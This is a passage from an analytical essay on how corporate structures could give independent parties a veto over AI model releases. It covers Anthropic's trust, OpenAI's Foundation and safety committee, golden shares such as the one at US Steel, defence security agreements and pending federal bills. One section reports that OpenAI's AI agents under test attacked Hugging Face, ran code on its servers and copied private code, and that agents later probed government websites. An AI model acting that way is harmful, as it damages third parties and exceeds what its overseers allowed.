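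Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current membership supports his objection. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises and Stubbs about physics, but neither has made a career of judging whether a model's test results are alarming. The directors on the safety and risk committee come from a drug company and the White House.

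Narasimhan may be a better choice than that criticism implies, since drug companies routinely decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. But a regulator makes the final decision, and the company first has to prove that the drug is safe enough.

### Older companies with trusts and foundations

Trusts and foundations have controlled large companies for generations, and their power to choose directors can be formidable. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, holds about 28% of the stock of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the company lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation and the board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. Within a month, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board.

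The trust that controls Hershey supports a school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the chocolate company, partly to diversify the school's wealth, and Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Local people feared for their jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction, and the trustees voted ten to seven to abandon the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning it cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion. In 2007 the trust replaced most of Hershey's directors because it was unhappy with the company's performance.

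Both guardians acted decisively against a board, so trustees do sometimes use their power. But they acted over growth, price and management, and each had a large financial stake. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, and they would have to confront successful founders over a risk that may never materialise, without a fall in the share price to show that something was wrong. Hershey's trustees were also stopped by an attorney general, and no attorney general has the same established role in supervising a private purpose trust like Anthropic's.

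Research on Danish companies is moderately encouraging. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Foundation ownership may not be the cause, because founders who give a company to a foundation may already have been running unusually stable businesses. A patient owner also isn't necessarily cautious about products, and a foundation that is reluctant to replace managers could be slower to confront a reckless manager.

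The German engineering company Bosch comes closest to Anthropic's separation of votes from profits. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its capital but doesn't vote the shares. A separate trust company, whose partners include former Bosch executives, has about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital. This arrangement has lasted since 1964 and has kept Bosch free of pressure from outside investors. But the trust company's control of the votes didn't prevent lapses in supervision, for which prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million in 2019, after it had supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

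## What if a nonprofit controls the company? The case of OpenAI

The controlling shareholder of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a nonprofit with a safety mission, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation chooses every director of the business, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop a release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, doesn't have the votes to remove anyone on that committee. The Foundation's directors could weaken the committee, though, and nearly all of them also sit on the board of the business.

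### A controller with 26% of the shares

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit kept control. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which had criticized the original plan, called the result "a substantial improvement" on that plan but still contrary to the charity's mission.

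The Foundation holds 26% of the equity, according to Stokel-Walker. Its control comes from Class N stock, which carries the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors regardless of the size of that stake. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett calls this kind of oversight by a minority holder unusual.

Many of the terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for the state's promise not to object. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, sell material assets or change its stated mission. It also needs approval for any change to its charter or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the Class N holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". Preferred shareholders in the *Avatex* case kept their vote because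 of similar wording, so OpenAI Group couldn't easily use a merger to get rid of Class N.

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too. If they did, the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee had four members in November 2025 and was chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Under the memorandum, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*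 (2025) lists the same power among the conditions for Delaware's statement of no objection. The power wasn't entirely new, since OpenAI (2025) had already said the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. That could be stronger than a power to halt, because OpenAI couldn't release a model until the committee approved it. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI had not disclosed the contract's wording or explained what counts as a safety and security matter. Outsiders therefore can't tell which releases need approval.

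OpenAI Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. In the earlier example of a profitable launch with a 1% chance of catastrophe, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the profit. The Foundation is a shareholder too, so its stake shouldn't count either. But a director who wants to launch can still argue that the model will do humanity more good than harm, and the mission gives a judge little basis for disagreeing.

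### Who could take the power away

Suppose OpenAI's latest model helps testers make a pathogen, and the committee halts its release. Altman can't replace the committee by signing a written consent, because its members are directors of the Foundation, which has no shareholders. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. If OpenAI Group launched the model anyway, the Foundation could remove the Group directors responsible and sue under the contract.

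All of this assumes that most of the Foundation's directors support the committee. The committee's powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024, and a board can normally change its own resolutions. The memorandum makes that harder by providing that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The Foundation must also notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

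Replacing the committee's members, however, wouldn't obviously change its authority, so a majority of the Foundation's board might be able to remove the members who objected without telling the state, as long as the new chair wasn't also a director of the business. The memorandum names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't guarantee how long he will stay.

Larger changes would take longer, because the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the business, or a material reduction in the rights of Class N. The notice period doesn't begin until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. But the state only has a right to notice, so it would have to go to court to stop a change it opposed. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court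 in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

Delaware's attorney general can also act, because under Delaware law that office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor. Private plaintiffs have a harder time. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its move away from its charitable origins, and Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026. The attorneys general could more easily challenge the abolition of the committee than a bad decision by it, since a court would probably defer to directors who had studied a model's risks and decided to accept them.

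No term of the memorandum expires when OpenAI lists its shares. The Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only its board can decide to give up that stock. Because Class N already exists, OpenAI also avoids the exchanges' restrictions on adding special voting stock after a listing. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June but that Altman has ruled one out for 2026.

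The greater danger is that OpenAI renegotiates the terms before it lists. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because investors disliked the structure. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both Class N's powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing. A prospectus should provide part of that confirmation, since it would have to describe the voting rights of each class of stock.

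### Management decides first

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, although the committee can intervene. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hadn't updated it by September 2026 to include the committee's power to halt a release.

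A second policy is backed by legal penalties but commits the company to less. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. Not For Private Gain notes that it omits the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability.

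The committee has delayed models. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice and had delayed other models by requesting more information before a final review. He said nobody had pushed back. His account suggests that the committee normally reviews major models before release, which is more than the word "oversight" implies. But he described requests rather than orders, and when and why the committee made them isn't public. The committee is not known to have permanently blocked a model or held one back against management's open opposition.

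A veto over releases also can't prevent harm from models that are still in testing. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on its servers and copied private code. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

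The committee's authority extends to model development, so it might have been able to stop these tests, but only if someone had told it about the warning signs. It isn't public whether anyone did. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the months after the attack. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on its Astra model, as its framework required, because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) then reported a two-week pause in training. The second pause came in September, after AI agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in either pause. If management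 made both decisions alone, they are evidence that management was cautious, but they don't show that the committee has power over it.

A committee of part-time directors needs staff to find problems of this kind. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation could fix this itself, because the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what is reasonable.

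### November 2023

The nonprofit's board had to take back OpenAI's chief executive after dismissing him, even though it had full legal control of the company. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No shareholder could overrule the directors or vote them out. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, one of its main investors, and other investors pressed for Altman's return. He returned four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors behind it left the board.

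An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety. Testimony at Musk's trial fits that finding. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors behind the dismissal, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. People still dispute the exact reasons for the dismissal.

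The dismissal showed that employees can defeat a board if enough of them are ready to leave together, but it didn't directly test a safety veto. A committee that holds back one model is asking for much less than a board that removes a popular chief executive. Few employees would resign over a month's delay, particularly if they could read the test results. If the committee held the model back for a year while competitors released similar ones, its position would look more like the 2023 board's.

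### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks the final agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. She still worries about directors who sit on both boards, and told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that OpenAI doesn't have to disclose much, which makes its governance hard to judge.

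The Foundation has a large financial interest of its own, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. A director who cared only about curing diseases might therefore hesitate to halt a launch. The charter's rule against considering shareholders' financial interests should exclude that reasoning from safety decisions, but it is hard to check what a director was thinking.

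Recent appointments have increased the overlap between the two boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both in July. According to Not For Private Gain, their companies are prominent OpenAI customers.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about a delay has since provided a little evidence of control, but it is weak because nobody opposed the delay.

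OpenAI's best reply to these objections is that Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. Kolter can attend every meeting of the business's board and receives the same information as its directors. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano as a director, put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the business's board. Few company directors are as well qualified to interpret a model's test results. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend, until 2021, then founded a nonprofit research centre on the subject and later evaluated models for the US government.

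Kolter and Christiano may still be unable to halt a release by themselves. The committee's other three members sat on both boards in 2025. If all three have stayed and nobody else has joined, Kolter and Christiano hold only two of its five seats. The Foundation could largely answer the objection by giving most of the seats to directors who have no role in the business, and by promising the attorneys general not to remove those directors during a dispute over a release.

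### The Harvard objection

Most critics fear that OpenAI's nonprofit directors will give in to investors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that such "mission guardians" might also overreach. Investors can't remove them, and a company can't design incentives for a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity, so the guardians answer only to themselves.

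They say guardians have hurt both investors and their own mission at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, two of the three companies that have had them. By their account, OpenAI's directors risked wiping out the investors in 2023, apparently at least partly for safety, and ended up with a less safe company. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and prominent safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained now than they were in 2023. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything crazy soon, but he thinks the structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable.

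Fried and Reiter are largely right about the law. The Foundation's directors choose their successors, and an attorney general can challenge a breach of duty but can't replace directors for poor judgment alone. A future board could be reckless as easily as overcautious, and neither investors nor the public could vote it out.

Their evidence that guardians backfire is much weaker, as it comes from only two companies. The independent review of Altman's dismissal didn't blame a safety dispute, so it is a doubtful example of directors going too far for a safety mission. Nobody knows whether the researchers would have stayed if the board had done nothing. The investors did very well despite the danger. If 26% of OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, the whole company is worth about $770 billion. Employees and investors were also a powerful practical constraint on the directors of 2023, whose decision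 they reversed in four days.

As with Ben & Jerry's, the argument is weaker against a narrow power to refuse a release than against broader powers, such as the Foundation's power to replace the whole board. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that guardians would be much less able to protect the public if investors could remove them.

Their point about competitors is harder to answer. If guardians at one company give up a profitable opportunity, companies without guardians will rush to take it. A veto at OpenAI may therefore delay a dangerous capability only until the next developer catches up. Even a few months could help if the model can break into computer systems, because software makers could use the time to fix the flaws it finds. The delay is most useful at the company with the longest lead, but that company also has the most to lose by waiting.

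Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove, and even OpenAI hardly chose them, because it began as a charity and couldn't easily escape that status once it needed investors. Gioino notes that when Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded their own AI companies, neither adopted a similar structure. To copy OpenAI, a founder like Mark Zuckerberg would have to let a foundation choose every director, which would give up far more control than letting outsiders block a release.

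## Can a golden share or a government agreement make the veto last?

A golden share can preserve a veto even when one owner holds every ordinary vote, as long as the charter protects the share and its holder is willing to use the veto. The US president can block plant closures at US Steel even though Japan's Nippon Steel owns the company. But Nippon accepted that arrangement because it needed the government's permission to buy US Steel. A founder who already controls an AI developer doesn't have that reason to accept a golden share, because keeping control requires no permission.

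### How the share would work

In the earlier charter design, the Class S shares elect three directors, who hold the veto. A golden share can give the veto directly to a shareholder, whom a founder can't vote out the way they can a director. The charter creates a class with one share and lists the actions the company can't take without the written consent of that share's holder. Laster noted in *Moelis* that "a single golden share" could lawfully carry such vetoes.

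For the company in the example, the charter could provide:

> Without the written consent of the holder of the Safety Share, the Corporation will not, directly or indirectly, by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer of assets or otherwise: (a) Release a Covered Model; (b) issue a second Safety Share or redeem the first; or (c) change this article. Any such act without that consent is void.

The words before the list prevent anyone from using a merger or conversion to get around the veto. Item (b) stops the founder's allies on the board from cancelling the share or giving a friend another one, and item (c) stops them from deleting the veto and then launching. Making unauthorised acts void prevents anyone from ratifying them later. The company should adopt the clause before its shares are listed, because the exchanges restrict new voting rights afterwards.

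Declaring a release void doesn't undo it, so the holder needs the test results some weeks before each planned release. Ideally, the holder would also have some physical control over the release. For example, the company could set up its systems so that nobody can publish a model's weights without a cryptographic key that the holder keeps.

### The president's share in US Steel

The American government got its first golden share through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. President Biden blocked Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and approved the deal in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The agreement is confidential, but according to *White House Secures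 Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the disclosed terms include $11 billion of investment by Nippon and a golden share with no economic value.

The vetoes are in US Steel's charter, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the version from June 2025. Without consent, the company can't:

- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035
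- reduce or delay the promised investment
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business
- let its average steel price over six months fall below 85% of a market index
- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or amend almost anything in the charter.

The ban covers steps taken "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", and any act without consent is void.

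That charter gives the power of consent to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* therefore argued that this wasn't a golden share. That distinction now matters less. In November 2025, Trump (2025) described himself in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* as the holder of the company's Class G preferred stock under a newer charter. He passed the consent powers to a Commerce Department official, William Kimmitt, and appointed a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, to the one board seat that the share controls. S&P Global reported that the companies had described that seat as one for an independent director. Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon, but he is a government employee whom the president can replace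 at will.

The government has used the share once, as a threat. In early September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where about 800 people work, though it promised not to lay them off. On 19 September it reversed the decision. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). US Steel wouldn't discuss that account.

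Nippon could have replaced every ordinary director at US Steel, but it still backed down within weeks. This is the best evidence that a veto can restrain a controller. It doesn't show that the charter clause alone was enough, because no court has had to enforce it and a steelmaker has other reasons to avoid a quarrel with the government that sets tariffs on its foreign competitors. The *Harvard Law Review* comment considers the rights enforceable, but notes that Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of foreign investment, thinks the government's enforcement options are relatively weak. The veto also had a better chance of working because US Steel announced its plan before carrying it out, and a plant that stops taking slabs can start again.

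One of the comment's arguments for golden shares applies well to AI. An ordinary security agreement has to set fixed rules in advance, whereas the holder of a golden share can review each decision and discuss it with the company. This gives the holder an advantage over a fixed limit, because nobody today can list the abilities that will make a model too dangerous in 2029.

Discretion also makes the share unpredictable. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, covers the steelworkers' union's contract negotiations that year. It quotes the law professor Alvin Velazquez, who said the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president, but otherwise "it's a wild card". Other experts expected the company to be more cautious about wages, since it now needs federal approval to change many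 of its investment plans. Much of this burden comes from the number of decisions the share covers, so a share that could block only model releases would not restrict the rest of the business.

CFIUS can't impose a similar share on Mark Zuckerberg, because it deals with foreign investors. It might be able to impose one if an AI developer raised money from a foreign state fund, since it can review some minority investments in sensitive technology as well as takeovers. Otherwise the founder would have to agree to one voluntarily. Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, did something similar in 2025. According to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, Austal gave the Australian government information and veto rights over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary, and an option to buy the subsidiary if control of the group changes.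 But Austal wanted protection against a takeover, which a controlling founder already has.

### European golden shares and the courts

Britain made golden shares common in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies and often kept a single share with a veto over takeovers. In the water and electricity industries, golden shares stopped any investor from casting more than 15% of the votes. After the shares expired, buyers acquired all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies within two years. The limits had evidently held buyers back, and a safety share with an expiry date could stop working just as abruptly.

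European Union law removed many golden shares. The European Court of Justice held that they could deter investors from other member states and so restricted the free movement of capital, even if the government never used them. A government could justify a golden share only if it served an overriding public interest and went no further than necessary. ECGI counts 18 rulings between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements survived. The court struck down Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA. It also ruled against a German law that protected Volkswagen, although Germany kept the law's 20% blocking minority after a second case.

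Belgium's golden shares in its energy network were among those upheld. The government could object only to particular decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, had to act within short deadlines, and had to give reasons that a court could review. These rulings wouldn't affect a private foundation's share in a Delaware company, because they rest on European limits on what governments may do. The Belgian design is still a useful model, with one change. In Belgium, a decision stood if the government didn't respond, but if the holder of a safety share doesn't respond, that should count as refusal. Requiring the holder to give written reasons would make it harder to use the veto for an unrelated purpose.

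The political scientist Benjamin Werner, whose work ECGI summarises, found that after the rulings governments gave up their golden shares more readily when another institution already protected the same interest. Britain could abandon its shares in water and electricity because regulators supervised both industries, while Germany and Italy had no equivalent safeguard and resisted for years. Golden shares have therefore often served as a substitute for regulation. They have survived where the national interest is strong enough, and Holland & Knight (2025) cites Britain's share in the defence company BAE Systems and France's in Thales as examples.

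### Who should hold a safety share?

A private foundation can hold a golden share too. In 2018 the founders of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave the Purpose Foundation a small stake with a veto over any sale of the company or payout of its profits. Advocates call this steward ownership. The people who run the company keep nearly all the other votes, and the foundation has nothing to do unless someone tries to sell the company or take money out. The holder of a safety share would have much more work, because it might have to judge several models a year, each on technical evidence that experts dispute.

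| Holder | Independence from the founder | Expertise | Liability | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's nominee | Very low | Depends on the person | Low if the founder agrees to cover it | Low, except through the founder |
| Foundation | High if it has its own money and chooses its own trustees | Has to be hired | Moderate | Moderate |
| Outside evaluator | Doubtful if the company pays it or controls its access to models | High | High, because it both tests and approves | Moderate, and higher if it wants government contracts |
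| Government | High | Good in specialist agencies, but uneven | Low, because the law protects most policy decisions from damages | Very high |

The founder's nominee is unsuitable to hold the golden share. Even an honest nominee owes the position to the founder, and may consent to abolishing the share as readily as to releasing a model.

An evaluator knows most about the models, but if it depends on a developer for fees or early access, it has a reason not to refuse too often. It could also face lawsuits from people harmed by a model it approved, or from shareholders after it refused one. Anyone who exercises board powers under a charter may take on duties like a director's. The charter should therefore give any holder of the veto the same protection from damages as directors, and the company should promise to pay the holder's legal costs.

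Governments have the most power and the least predictable motives. In mid-2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the federal government's request, days after a government order led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The order was meant to keep the technology from foreign nationals, and the government soon lifted it. So the state can restrain a release without owning a share, but it may do so for reasons other than the model's danger, and it can quickly reverse its decision.

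OpenAI was also considering giving the government 5% of its stock. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observed that this would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a release. At a valuation of about $770 billion, the stake would be worth $38.5 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the government $385 million. That is trivial for the Treasury but would matter more to officials who had promised voters a share of the profits.

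R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism. But it uses "golden share" to mean a partial equity stake, and most of its objection is to ownership. A share with no claim on profits avoids the financial conflict of interest, but an administration could still trade its consent for favours or refuse to approve models made by a political opponent's company.

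A foundation is the best holder of the four, provided that it can't consent until an outside evaluator has reported. The evaluator would supply the expertise without having to make the decision. The foundation would need an endowment that the founder can't cut off, and the charter should name a successor in case it dissolves, as US Steel's charter names the two departments that follow the president. No drafting can entirely prevent the foundation's trustees from being timid or captured.

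### Directors with a security clearance

American defence contractors with foreign owners have long worked under agreements that limit what the owner can do. A company needs a government facility clearance to do classified work, and the government won't normally clear a company under foreign control unless the owner accepts these limits.

Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps some directors of its own, but outside directors must outnumber them. The outside directors are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its parent, and the Pentagon's security agency must approve each one. They and the company's cleared officers form a government security committee that oversees classified information and exports. The parent can't overrule that committee on security matters. Under the standard terms, the parent also can't complete the removal of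 an outside director until the agency has approved a replacement.

A proxy agreement takes more control away from the parent, which hands its voting rights to American proxy holders approved by the agency. The proxy holders sit on the board and run the company independently. The parent still receives the profits and keeps a say in a few fundamental matters, such as selling the business.

The American subsidiary of BAE Systems operates under a special security agreement. The defence electronics company Leonardo DRS also operated under one when it listed on Nasdaq in 2022, although its Italian parent owned about 80% of the shares. A listed company can therefore have directors whom its controlling shareholder can't freely replace.

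Parent companies obey these agreements because the government can suspend or withdraw the contractor's clearance, and a contractor that depends on classified work would then lose most of its business. To restrain an AI founder in the same way, the government would need something equally valuable to withhold. Losing a modest defence contract wouldn't deter Meta's founder, because Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and a founder with a small stake bears little of any loss. The same loss would be a stronger deterrent at a smaller developer that relied on government customers.

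The government must also be willing to carry out the threat. If its own agencies relied on the company's models, withdrawing a clearance would hurt them too. The agreement would have to cover public releases, since existing ones protect classified information and don't cover whether a product is safe for everyone else. The rules on foreign ownership don't apply to an American founder, so Congress would have to extend them or the government would have to write similar terms into its contracts. Requiring every developer to get a permit before releasing an advanced model would give the government more leverage than any of these contracts.

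### Writing the power into law

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that state corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Its members would be three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, who could be chosen from a public list kept by the National Venture Capital Association. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a system for holding management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen compare it with the audit committee and argue that AI safety is important enough to justify the cost to young companies.

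This would make it harder for a founder to have no safety directors, but it wouldn't give those directors a veto. The committee reviews and recommends, and the proposal neither lets it block a release nor protects its members from removal. The founder could replace three cautious experts with three more confident ones. A venture capital association is also an odd choice to keep the list, since its members profit from launches. A legislature that wanted a binding committee would have to add an approval right, a limit on removals, and a right for someone outside the company to sue. Even then, a founder could try to reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did, because each state's corporate law governs the companies incorporated there.

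Federal law would avoid that problem. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI (ARI 2026). They argued that companies can't be trusted to write their own rules and that independent evaluation should be mandatory, including before a company uses a model internally.

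By early December Congress had three serious proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a veto because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

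A federal licensing requirement is the only arrangement that doesn't need the founder's consent. The founder can't remove it by shareholder vote, and replacement directors who launched without a licence would knowingly be breaking the law.

Laws can also make a release harder to stop. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Regulators also change with administrations. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does, but a later president could appoint people who approve everything.

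A board veto would still be useful if one of these bills passed. Directors can learn about a problem while a model is in training, months before a regulator receives an application, and they can act on a suspicion that wouldn't justify an official order. They could set a stricter standard than the legal minimum, or cover models that fall just below the threshold for a licence. The regulator could help the directors by making the company disclose any attempt to remove them, and by treating any such attempt as a reason to review the model again. A licence would permit a release without requiring it, so the directors could still refuse a model that the government had approved, even one that its own agencies wanted to use.
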